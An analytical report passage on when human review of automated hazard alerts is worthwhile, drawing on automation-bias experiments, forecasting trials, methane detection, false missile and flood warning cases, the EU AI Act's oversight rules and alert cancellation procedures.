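Someone who checks each alert before it goes out could keep a signal meant for factory machines from reaching the public, but could also block or delay a true warning. The formula for when review is worthwhile requires the rates at which reviewers do each, and nobody appears to have measured both for a public alert system. Laboratory experiments, forecasting trials and past emergencies each provide part of the answer.

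### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking. A reviewer with this bias approves false alarms and overlooks events that the software did not flag.

Most of the recent experiments measure only how often people accept wrong output. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 560 assessments with advice, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7 percent of all assessments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the experts adopt the AI's answer more often, but it seemed to make their estimates less accurate when they did.

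The balance between 29 and 38 depends on how often the AI was wrong, so better advice would have produced a better result. The 7 percent is more useful for judging reviewers, because it shows that experts sometimes abandon a correct judgement. A duty officer who sees the alert before the data has not yet formed a judgement to defend.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other.

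Some of the automation bias found in laboratories may come from participants who don't care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Professional forecasters may therefore do better than the average participant, although the pathology result shows that expertise doesn't remove the problem.

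The design of the reviewer's screen can also affect how many errors are corrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. If approving an alert takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, an agency should expect its staff to approve too many alerts.

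### Watching for something that rarely happens

Reviewers can also overlook events that the software missed, and older experiments suggest that this is a larger problem. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but failed to point out a few events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 percent of those events, compared with 97 percent for students who watched the same gauges without an aid.

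The students were not pilots, so the size of the gap may be different in a warning centre. But the study directly tested what happens when people take an alarm's silence to mean that nothing is wrong, which the two experiments on accepting advice did not measure.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

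In the earlier example, only about a tenth of alerts for the rare hazard were real. If reviewers of such alerts blocked 16 percent of the real ones instead of the assumed 5 percent, the net benefit of reviewing slow-flood alerts would fall from 5.8 to 3.7 units a year, but review would still be worthwhile.

Practice could help, but automation reduces the opportunities for it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the problem described in the 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. Automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while weakening the skills they need to do it.

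### Forecasters and automated storm guidance

Forecasters are better test subjects than students because judging dangerous storms is their job. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers brought 30 participants from the US National Weather Service to a testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, to work with software that outlined storms and gave the probability of severe weather. *Development of a Human-Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* describes four ways of dividing the work between forecasters and the software.

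| Level | Who outlines the danger area | Who sets its movement, probability and text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | forecaster | forecaster |
| 2 | forecaster | software, unless the forecaster changes it |
| 3 | software | software, unless the forecaster changes it |
| 4 | software | software |

Level 4 differed from an automated public warning. In the later trials, the software gave every storm it outlined an advisory, a lesser product that only a forecaster could raise to a warning.

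Forecasters came to accept the software's outlines more readily than its probabilities. In 2015 they made about 60 percent of their forecasts by hand, but a year later they used level 3 for more than 80 percent. When they used the software's first guess, they changed the outline only 10 to 20 percent of the time, but in most cases they rewrote the text and the probability trend more than 80 percent of the time. Their use of the suggested probabilities rose from about 5 to 30 percent in 2017, after developers replaced a simple decline over time with a predicted trend.

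Forecasters still handled tornadoes manually. An early version of the software had outlined so many possible tornadoes that forecasters deleted the outlines and started again. Gillespie, LaDue and Karstens report in *Tornado Warning Decision Making with the Probabilistic Hazard Information Tool* that tornado forecasts caused the highest mental workload of any hazard in the trials. In one replayed storm, an advisory was useful because the forecaster could issue it without being sure. It came 19 minutes before a brief tornado, which ended before the forecaster could upgrade the advisory to a warning.

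It is much less clear whether all this editing improved the forecasts. In *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance*, Harrison, Karstens and McGovern (2017) report from a preliminary analysis that forecasters had trouble understanding the basis for the software's output and made frequent, "sometimes detrimental" changes to it. The abstract doesn't include a count of good and bad changes. In a later three-month comparison, the software's storm areas caught about as many severe weather reports as official warnings did at the same lead times. One of the two may still have raised more false alarms, so similar hit rates don't show that they were equally good.

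In *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe a more controlled test from spring 2022. They randomly assigned participants to two groups that forecast the same storms an hour at a time. Both groups had an experimental weather model, and one also had probabilities from a machine-learning model. Weather Service forecasters who had these probabilities did better on a measure that rewards hits and penalises false alarms. Their advantage was 20 to 25 percent for hail and wind and over 50 percent for tornadoes, though there were few tornadoes.

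Participants who were not Weather Service forecasters but had the guidance did about as well as or better than the professionals without it, though many of these participants were researchers who knew severe weather well. The guidance didn't reduce the work, since the group that had it reported looking at more products, and it didn't make forecasters significantly more confident.

The experiment is good evidence that software helps forecasters, but it had no arm in which the software forecast alone, so it can't show whether forecasters improved on the guidance or would have done better to copy it. In earlier work that McCloskey cites, a machine-learning model's day-ahead hail forecasts were at least as good overall as the human forecasts. McCloskey studied forecasts from the national Storm Prediction Center and concluded that the forecasters added value by considering variables the model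 left out.

### What waiting cost in North Dakota

Since 2023, some Weather Service offices have had automated storm guidance during real events, while forecasters still decide on every warning. *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025) describes, minute by minute, several tornadoes in North Dakota on the night of June 27, 2025. Readers can use the times it gives to work out when software with a fixed threshold would have issued a warning by itself.

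| First tornado report (UTC) | Forecasters' warning | Software reached 50% | Software reached 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:41 | 3 minutes before | 19 minutes before | not before the tornado |
| 03:14 | 10 minutes before | at least 13 minutes before | at least 9 minutes before |
| 03:25 | at about the same time | at least 7 minutes before | at least 7 minutes before |
| 03:44 | at about the same time | at least 8 minutes before | at least 8 minutes before |

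An automatic alert with a 50 percent threshold would have warned of all four tornadoes before the forecasters did, but it would also have produced false alarms. Even at an 80 percent threshold, 55 percent of the software's predictions that night were false, counted every two minutes rather than per storm. Raising the threshold to 90 percent cut the false share to 33 percent but also reduced the share of tornadoes detected from 85 to 53 percent.

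The forecasters did clearly better on the first storm. The software's probability peaked at about 70 percent before the tornado, so a rule to warn at 80 percent would have given no warning. The forecasters warned three minutes ahead. They also kept a warning in place for a second tornado from that storm almost an hour later, when the software's estimate had dropped to between 25 and 40 percent.

The times show that a cautious reviewer can use up most of a short lead time without making any obvious mistake, but one night is not enough to show which arrangement is better. Calhoun and colleagues chose an event in which forecasters had found the guidance particularly helpful, and the forecasters were watching that guidance when they decided. A radar fault called side-lobe contamination also affected some of the tornado probabilities.

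Forecasters in other offices gave examples of review working well. Forecasters in one office noticed a rising tornado probability, rechecked the radar and upgraded a thunderstorm warning to a tornado warning. Those in another reported false detections over hilly terrain in Arkansas that were "easy to resolve". Forecasters generally preferred guidance that predicted too much severe weather to guidance that predicted too little, because they could discard the excess themselves. That preference makes sense only while a person reviews the guidance before an alert goes out, so an agency that later removed the reviewer would also need to raise the threshold for issuing alerts.

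### Methane plumes checked by analysts

The fullest count of detections that human reviewers remove comes from monitoring methane leaks, a slower hazard. The United Nations Environment Programme uses satellites to find large leaks and notifies the companies and governments responsible. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the machine-learning detector that now searches the images. The detector averages the output of five neural networks and outlines possible plumes, but analysts must confirm a leak before anyone is notified.

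The table shows the first eleven months of operation, by satellite instrument.

| Instrument | Real plumes the detector found | Real plumes only analysts found | False detections | Not yet reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMIT | 1,990 | 707 | 12,469 | 81,900 |
| EnMAP | 659 | 248 | 14,066 | 18,507 |
| PRISMA | 202 | 121 | 2,203 | 12,371 |
| Total | 2,851 | 1,076 | 28,738 | 112,778 |

Ninety-one percent of the detections that analysts had judged were false. Without review, companies and governments would have received about ten false notices for every true one, and would probably have stopped reading them. Analysts also searched the images themselves and found 1,076 plumes that the detector had missed, or 27 percent of all known plumes. A reviewer who sees only the alerts cannot find events that the software missed.

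The analysts could compare a suspected plume with maps of pipelines and other infrastructure, the wind direction, and images of the same place from other days and other satellites. A bright patch that appears in every image is probably rock or a road. For the archive used to train the detector, at least two analysts checked every plume independently, and a third had to confirm any that led to a notification.

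The weakness is the backlog of unreviewed detections in the last column. Analysts had judged 31,589 detections in eleven months, and at that pace they would need more than three years to review the remaining 112,778. Many of these may need no further work, because an analyst can confirm one plume in an image without clearing the false detections around it. But some images may contain leaks that nobody has looked at, and alerts for those leaks are no more useful than missed events until someone reads them. Růžička and colleagues expect one planned NASA satellite to produce ten times as much data as EMIT.

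On 200 full test images, the five networks together raised about 1,500 false alarms and found 207 of 311 plumes. An earlier learned model raised about 5,800 false alarms and found 137 plumes. Applying a threshold to the methane measurements found 225 plumes but raised over 79,000 false alarms. Růžička and colleagues also propose sorting detections so that analysts see the most likely ones first.

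The study can't measure the analysts' own error rate because it scores the detector against their judgement. A real plume that they wrongly reject counts as a false detection. The screen may make this mistake more likely, since analysts mark the plumes they accept and then delete all the others with one click.

A methane leak can last for days or months, so a day-long review does little harm. In Oman, operators repaired a faulty valve and a leaking pipe within 48 hours of a notification.

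### False missile warnings

The best-known argument for keeping a person in charge comes from missile warning. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and judged the warning false within minutes. In June 1980, a failed computer chip made American displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. The numbers differed between command posts, and the sensors had again detected no missiles.

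On the night of September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would not begin with so few. Ground radar later showed no missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the alert. Much of this account comes from Petrov himself, and his reasoning would have been wrong if an attack had begun with a few missiles.

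In 1979 and 1980 the reviewers succeeded because they could reach the original sensors without going through the faulty computers. Fighter aircraft took off during the 1979 review, and bomber crews started their engines during the 1980 one. Commanders could reverse both steps, and only the decision to retaliate had to wait for the review.

These cases are weak support for reviewing ordinary hazard alerts. Acting on a false missile warning could have started a nuclear war, so even a slow and fallible reviewer was worth having. After a false earthquake alert, people usually just take cover under a table for a minute.

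A person, not a detector, set off Hawaii's false missile alert of January 13, 2018. According to the *Preliminary Report* (2018) of the FCC, the US communications regulator, the state's emergency agency told the public at 8:07 a.m. that a ballistic missile was coming. A supervisor had started a drill with a recording that included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill", and the employee who sent the alert believed the threat was real.

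According to the FCC's final report, quoted in the Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert. A misunderstanding between two shift supervisors also left the drill without enough supervision. A second person who checked with the military, instead of relying on the same recording, would very probably have stopped the alert.

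Correcting Hawaii's false missile alert took longer than the eight minutes Japan needed in October 2026. Inside Towers' *Lessons Learned Over Hawaii’s False Missile Alert* reports that the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency took 13 minutes to post a correction on social media and 38 minutes to send one through the alert systems. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) attributes both the alert and the delay to human error and inadequate safeguards. People who can send an alert in seconds need to be able to cancel it just as fast, which requires writing the cancellation message and deciding who may send it in advance.

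### Floods in Valencia and Texas

Requiring a human decision can also delay a true warning. On October 29, 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest level, for parts of Valencia province shortly after 7:30 a.m. The regional government's emergency committee met at 5 p.m. and sent an alert to phones at 8:11 p.m., after floodwater had swept through several towns. More than 220 people died in the province. The judge investigating the deaths has said that the alert was late and its content was wrong.

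Only part of the twelve and a half hours was review time. A red rain warning covers a large area and doesn't show which streets will flood, so sending the loudest phone alert that morning would have told many people to act when they were in no danger. The delay in the late afternoon is harder to defend, because the flooding had begun by then. A rule that sent an alert when an upstream gauge passed a set level would not have needed a meeting first.

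More than 100 people died in Kerr County, Texas, in the flood of July 4, 2025. Weather Service forecasters issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m., and it went to phones without waiting for the county. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked a dispatcher to use the county's own system for calling and texting residents, and the dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve the message. Some residents received it about an hour later, and others only after 10 a.m. The county's emergency management coordinator later told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep during the first hours of the flood.

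An earlier county message might not have saved most of the victims. Many people were asleep, some had no phone signal, and the river had already risen dangerously by the time the firefighter called. But the firefighter who made the request at 4:22 a.m. could see the water, and asking a supervisor who couldn't see it took time without adding information.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

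On October 20, 2025, an AI system watching security cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student as carrying a gun. He was holding an empty crisp packet. The school district's safety staff reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. The principal, who did not know about the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called for more police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him before they found he was unarmed.

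The reviewers made the right decision, but it had no effect because the alert had already reached someone who could act on it. If the system had held the image back until the safety staff agreed, the principal would have had nothing to report. If the gun had been real, however, waiting would have delayed the police. A compromise would be to send the principal the picture with the alert, clearly marked as unconfirmed, and to route any call to the police through the staff checking it.

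### Approval before issue, for and against

The main argument for having people approve alerts before they are issued is that people can use information the software lacks. The methane analysts and the American missile officers did that, and removed errors that would have done real damage. The argument is much weaker if reviewers have only the information the software had. In the pathology experiment, people who saw the same image as the AI gave up more right answers than wrong ones.

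A person can also recognise an absurd result. Any seismologist would have immediately doubted the magnitude 9.9 result for Japan. Software can reject an impossible magnitude in a fraction of a second, so human review is worth its delay only for checks that can't be written as rules.

Opponents of human approval object first that it causes delay, and the evidence supports them for fast hazards. An earthquake alert leaves no time for approval. In North Dakota, forecasters' warnings for two of the four tornadoes came at about the same time as the first reports. In Kerr County, a request for approval delayed a message during a flood already under way. The objection doesn't hold for methane, because a leak that has lasted a week will usually still be there the next day.

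The experiments only partly support another objection, that reviewers end up approving everything. Participants switched to a wrong answer at rates of 4 to 9 percent, and the testbed forecasters overrode the software's probabilities most of the time. The more serious danger in these studies is that people stop looking for what the software has missed, and requiring approval before an alert is issued does not prevent this.

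Another reason to put a person in charge is that someone can then explain the decision and answer for it. That responsibility may also make officials hesitate, if they expect more blame for a false alarm than for a late warning. The delays in the flood cases are consistent with this, but confusion, absence or poor information could also have caused them.

On this evidence, requiring human approval before an alert goes out is justified for slow hazards with many false detections, and for any alert that could set off an irreversible response. It isn't justified for earthquakes. Tornadoes and flash floods are difficult cases because they leave time for only a quick check.

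### Conditions for useful review

Review has to fit into the lead time left after allowing for alert delivery and protective action. If a flash flood will arrive in 40 minutes, delivery takes 5 minutes and people need 20 to reach high ground, the reviewer has at most 15 minutes, and each minute used reduces the public's safety margin. An agency has to plan for the time review takes at 4 a.m., including waking the reviewer, rather than the time it takes in a drill.

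Reviewers also need quick access to information that didn't come through the detector. In 1979, the officers could contact the sensor stations within minutes because the lines to them already existed.

The number of alerts has to suit the number of staff. In Cincinnati's water system, 15 alerts a month, at a median of 4.5 minutes each, took staff little more than an hour. The methane analysts judged almost 2,900 detections a month and still fell behind. Too few alerts are also a problem, because someone who sees one real event in ten years gets no practice. Supervisors can add recorded events to the queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they miss. They must keep these tests separate from the live alert system, because the false warnings of 1979 and 2018 both began with training material.

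The person who checks an alert should also have the authority to send or cancel it. The Kerr County dispatcher had a request from the scene but needed permission to act on it, and the reviewers in Baltimore County could cancel the alert but not the response to it. An agency can give duty staff this authority by agreeing in advance when they may act alone. It should also ensure that a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert and that someone confirms reading it.

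Finally, the system needs a default for when the reviewer doesn't respond. Suppose a flood detector gives an hour's warning, nine in ten of its alerts are false, and the reviewer fails to respond one time in ten. If the system sends no alert without a response, the public loses a tenth of all true warnings. If it instead sends the alert automatically after five minutes, those warnings arrive five minutes late, and the reviewer can still stop false alarms the other nine times out of ten. Sending is the better default for most natural hazards, because a missed event does far more harm than a false alarm. For a missile launch or a call to armed police, the system should do nothing irreversible until a person has responded, and should keep calling other people until someone does.

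## Rules and agency procedures for oversight

A law or written procedure shows what an agency's staff are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do. For example, the Japan Meteorological Agency promised in 2009 to test its whole earthquake warning system after every update, but an update in 2022 still left out a safeguard.

### The European Union's oversight duty

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely, and providers must help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Kerr County dispatcher lacked that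 authority and needed a supervisor's permission to send a message.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve an alert before it goes out. Its one strict approval rule covers software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight has to suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system works. An earthquake system whose staff can cancel alerts and shut it down could therefore probably comply, even if nobody sees the alerts before they go out.

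The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the date from which it applies.

| High-risk AI system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as critical infrastructure and emergency dispatch | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of some regulated products, such as lifts | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use on those dates | the date of a significant design change, if any |
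| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore doesn't yet bind anyone. A public authority that starts using a high-risk system in November 2027 could run it for almost three years before it had to comply, provided the design doesn't change significantly. Replacing a fixed rule with a learned detector would probably count as a significant change, but adjusting a threshold probably wouldn't.

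Article 14 of the AI Act does not directly cover AI safety components in trains or, since the July amendment, in factory machinery. Those products have their own safety laws, and the Commission can add requirements from the Act to the machinery rules.

### Does a public warning count as high-risk?

Some warning systems may not count as AI under the Act. Its definition covers software that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A siren that sounds when a river passes a set level is therefore outside the Act. ShakeAlert-style software is harder to classify because it makes complex estimates before it applies fixed thresholds. The July regulation lists expert and knowledge-based systems as AI technologies, so using human-written rules doesn't by itself determine whether a system counts as AI.

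An AI warning system is classified as high risk only if it has a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) give examples, several involving hazards.

| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | yes |
| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | yes |
| Wildfire prediction that automatically sends out fire crews | yes |
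| Flood or wildfire analysis for positioning crews in advance, confirmed by analysts and a commander | no |
| General disaster forecasting that monitors weather and seismic activity | no |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely power cut | no |

In critical infrastructure, a system is high-risk only if it is a safety component used in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the draft, it must also directly protect the infrastructure itself from physical harm. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the user must also be an organisation its government has designated as critical. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another.

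A public earthquake or flood alert probably falls outside the infrastructure category, because it protects people rather than a power grid or a road. It probably also falls outside the emergency-services category, which covers evaluating emergency calls and deciding when or where to send help. A system that dispatches fire engines could therefore face stricter rules than a public alert system, even if the alerts reach far more people.

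Some of the draft's reasoning covers only false alarms. For example, it excludes the grid warning partly because a mistaken warning would not itself cause a power cut. But if operators rely on the software and it misses a fault, they may lose the chance to prevent a power cut. The draft also treats similar systems differently. It includes an anomaly detector that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but excludes one whose findings a human operator checks. A contamination detector like Cincinnati's, where staff investigated each alert, could fit either example.

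The final guidelines may be broader, because the July regulation now defines a safety function as preventing or mitigating risks to people's health and safety or to property, with no requirement to protect the infrastructure itself. But the regulation did not add public warnings to the high-risk uses. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date. The final version will still be only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

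### What the UN agencies recommend

In July 2026, UN agencies launched a report on AI in early warning systems. *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems*, a summary from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, calls for "human oversight for life-safety decisions, and clear accountability frameworks." *Leveraging AI to Enhance Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*, from the International Telecommunication Union, makes the same recommendation.

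"Oversight" could mean approving each alert, supervising the system after alerts are issued, or setting its thresholds beforehand. If it meant approving each alert, the recommendation would rule out public earthquake alerts. One of the ITU's examples, the Chinese system MAZU, includes an app that sends alerts and evacuation advice directly to the public. The description doesn't identify anyone who approves them.

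The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) puts more weight on who is accountable for a warning. In WMO's *AI in Disaster Resilience* (2026), a speech at the report's launch, Secretary-General Celeste Saulo said that AI should strengthen national weather services, not replace them. She said people trust official warnings because they come from public institutions that "remain accountable to the communities they serve." A national agency could remain accountable in this way while using a fully automated system. The false alert in Cuba shows why accountability matters, because it was unclear who had sent it.

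WMO also considers rigorous verification essential before agencies use AI products operationally. But these are recommendations, and they include no maximum error rate and no time limit for correcting a false alert.

### The congressional letter after the Nevada alert

Six days after the false Nevada alert of December 2025, five members of Congress from California wrote to the director of the US Geological Survey (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking that never happened, and what safeguards there are to check unusual readings before an alert goes out. They also asked how the agency was working with state and local emergency managers, and what criteria it uses to decide whether to alert the public.

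Graff reports that a spokesman for the Interior Department, the agency's parent, soon called the cause "purely technical" and said experts had dealt with it quickly. That statement answered none of the four questions in useful detail. In January 2026 USGS published a much fuller account, though it was addressed to the public. USGS explained the false readings and acknowledged that existing safeguards "proved insufficient." It promised software changes but didn't specify any new check or discuss work with emergency managers. The alert criteria were already public.

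The letter contained no questions about late alerts or missed earthquakes, although ShakeAlert has had far more missed earthquakes than false alerts. If politicians ask questions only after false alarms, an agency may raise its alert thresholds too far.

### Japan's public reviews

Japan's Meteorological Service Act reserves public earthquake warnings for the Japan Meteorological Agency. Licensed companies may issue their own forecasts of shaking. In October 2016, some sent users false forecasts that the agency had not published.

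The agency discusses its errors with a panel of outside experts and publishes the papers. A March 2019 paper by the agency (気象庁) covers the false warning of January 2018, when the software treated two small earthquakes as one. The agency made three changes to the software and reran the event. The original warning had forecast shaking of intensity 5-upper, but the changed software forecast at most 3 and issued no public warning. The agency planned to install the changes that month, 14 months after the error.

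One of the changes excludes readings whose timing doesn't match the estimated epicentre. This check depends on the estimate being roughly right, which may be why it didn't prevent the overestimate of June 2024, when the software misplaced the epicentre.

The paper also gives the benefits and drawbacks of PLUM, which forecasts shaking from nearby measurements. In its first ten months, 14 earthquakes led to public warnings. Under the old method, two of these warnings would have come later and four would not have been issued. Shaking reached the warning level in three of those four earthquakes. PLUM reduced underestimates but caused more overestimates near the epicentre. Because the agency reported the errors as well as the successes, outsiders can judge whether the change was worthwhile.

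The Japan Meteorological Agency's performance targets are a weaker check. The agency reported that the share of forecasts that were too high or too low fell from an initial 10.7 percent to 1.9 percent in fiscal 2025, which its formula counts as 326 percent of the planned improvement. The target then expired. None of the agency's 27 indicators for fiscal 2026 measures the accuracy of earthquake warnings, and the false magnitude 9.9 warning came halfway through that year.

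The false alert in Sichuan shows that an institute outside China's official network can reach the public, but it doesn't show whether Chinese law allows this. The institute's log of its changing estimates is useful, but a review like Japan's would also explain the cause of the false alert and rerun the earthquake data through the repaired system.

### Updating and cancelling an alert

When staff supervise alerts after they are sent, any correction has to reach everyone who got the alert. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is an international message format that many warning systems use, including the US system behind Wireless Emergency Alerts. Every CAP message has an identifier, a sender, a time and a type. An "Alert" is a new warning, an "Update" replaces earlier messages, and a "Cancel" withdraws them. Updates and cancellations list the earlier messages they refer to, so receiving software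 can match them to those messages automatically.

An update is appropriate when the estimated magnitude of a real earthquake changes, and a cancellation when the reported earthquake never happened. CAP also has a status field that distinguishes actual warnings from exercises and tests. If the weather assistant that Fadurudeen studied had checked this field, it could have ignored the ten tsunami test messages.

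Cancelling an alert may not notify the people who have already received it. According to the FCC's preliminary report on Hawaii's false missile alert, the state agency cancelled the alert after five minutes. This stopped further transmission but sent no correction to phones that had already shown the alert. An agency therefore needs to prepare a plain-language correction to send with the cancellation.

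The way a correction is delivered can also make it confusing. In October 2026, some Japanese phones used the same chime for the cancellation as for the warning, so people could have mistaken it for a warning of a second earthquake. CAP has an acknowledgement message, but it only confirms that the receiving system accepted a message. A similar receipt would not have shown whether the principal in Baltimore County had read that the gun alert was cancelled.

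Cancelling a correct alert is usually worse than leaving a false one in place for another minute, because people may leave shelter just before the hazard arrives. An agency could therefore let software issue alerts by itself but require a person to approve cancellations. For earthquake alerts, software could speed up that decision by showing where stations have recorded almost no shaking even though the alert forecast strong shaking.

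### Tiered responses

In a tiered response, weak evidence triggers only actions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. More disruptive actions require stronger evidence. For example, NOAA's seabed gauges respond to an unusual reading only by reporting more often.

The cost-loss rule can set a threshold for each step. Suppose slowing trains costs a railway 1 unit and avoids 40 units of harm if a damaging earthquake follows, while stopping them costs 10 units and avoids 100. If stopping were the only option, the railway should act only when the probability of a damaging earthquake is above 10/100, or 10 percent. If it can also slow trains, it should start slowing them above 1/40, or 2.5 percent. Stopping costs 9 units more than slowing and avoids 60 more units of harm, so the railway should then stop trains only above 9/60, or 15 percent, which means stopping them less often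 than if it could not slow them.

Slowing a train also shortens the distance it needs if it has to stop later. With constant braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a train that has slowed from 300 to 200 kilometres an hour needs less than half the distance.

Tiered alerts can also fail when the software underestimates a hazard. When the first Türkiye earthquake of February 2023 struck at night, nearly everyone Google's system alerted got only the milder "Be Aware" notice, which would have woken few of them. An agency could make the milder tier more intrusive at night, but more people might then switch alerts off. No published trial appears to have tested whether tiered alerts protect more people than single-level alerts.

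### Comparing the procedures

People can oversee an automated system in other ways besides approving and cancelling alerts. The table compares six forms of oversight by the known failures each could have prevented or limited.

| What a person does | Relevant failure | Main limitation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each alert | Hawaii, 2018 | too slow for earthquakes | experiments and forecasting trials |
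| Cancels false alerts | Nevada, 2025; Japan, 2026 | cannot help with misses | recorded delays in a few cases |
| Sets thresholds | Los Angeles, 2019 | cannot correct a bad estimate | simulations and replay tests |
| Checks sensors | Nevada, 2025; Japan, August 2016 | removing stations can delay alerts | causes of past failures |
| Approves software updates | Japan, 2009 and 2026 | depends on what the tests include | replays after failures |
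| Audits results | Japan, January 2018 | comes after the harm | fewer false alarms in Japan after fixes |

People set thresholds, check sensors, test updates and audit results before or after an alert, so this work doesn't reduce lead time. That makes these procedures the most useful ones for earthquake alerts. They are also easier to neglect, because the system can seem to work normally for years without them.

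The case for testing updates is the strongest, because replaying a single past failure would probably have exposed Japan's missing safeguard. A promise to test was not enough, so a stronger procedure would require every update to pass a fixed list of replays before release, and would require developers to share the results with someone outside their team.

Sensor checks could have prevented the Nevada alert, but only if they had covered the communications link. Removing the broken seismometer would have left four stations with false readings, still enough to trigger an alert. Removing the three stations affected by the communications fault would have left only two. If that fault began only seconds before the alert, only software could have removed those stations in time. A person could still decide beforehand when the software should remove a station.

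Cancelling false alerts remains the least tested part of supervision, although operators rely on it when all other safeguards have failed. The Japanese and Hawaiian cases show how long a correction can take, but not how many people saw it or what they did next. An agency could measure its delay by playing a recorded false alert into a separate copy of its system, without warning the duty staff, and timing how long they take to prepare a correction for sending. Neither Article 14 nor the UN recommendations specifically require this exercise.
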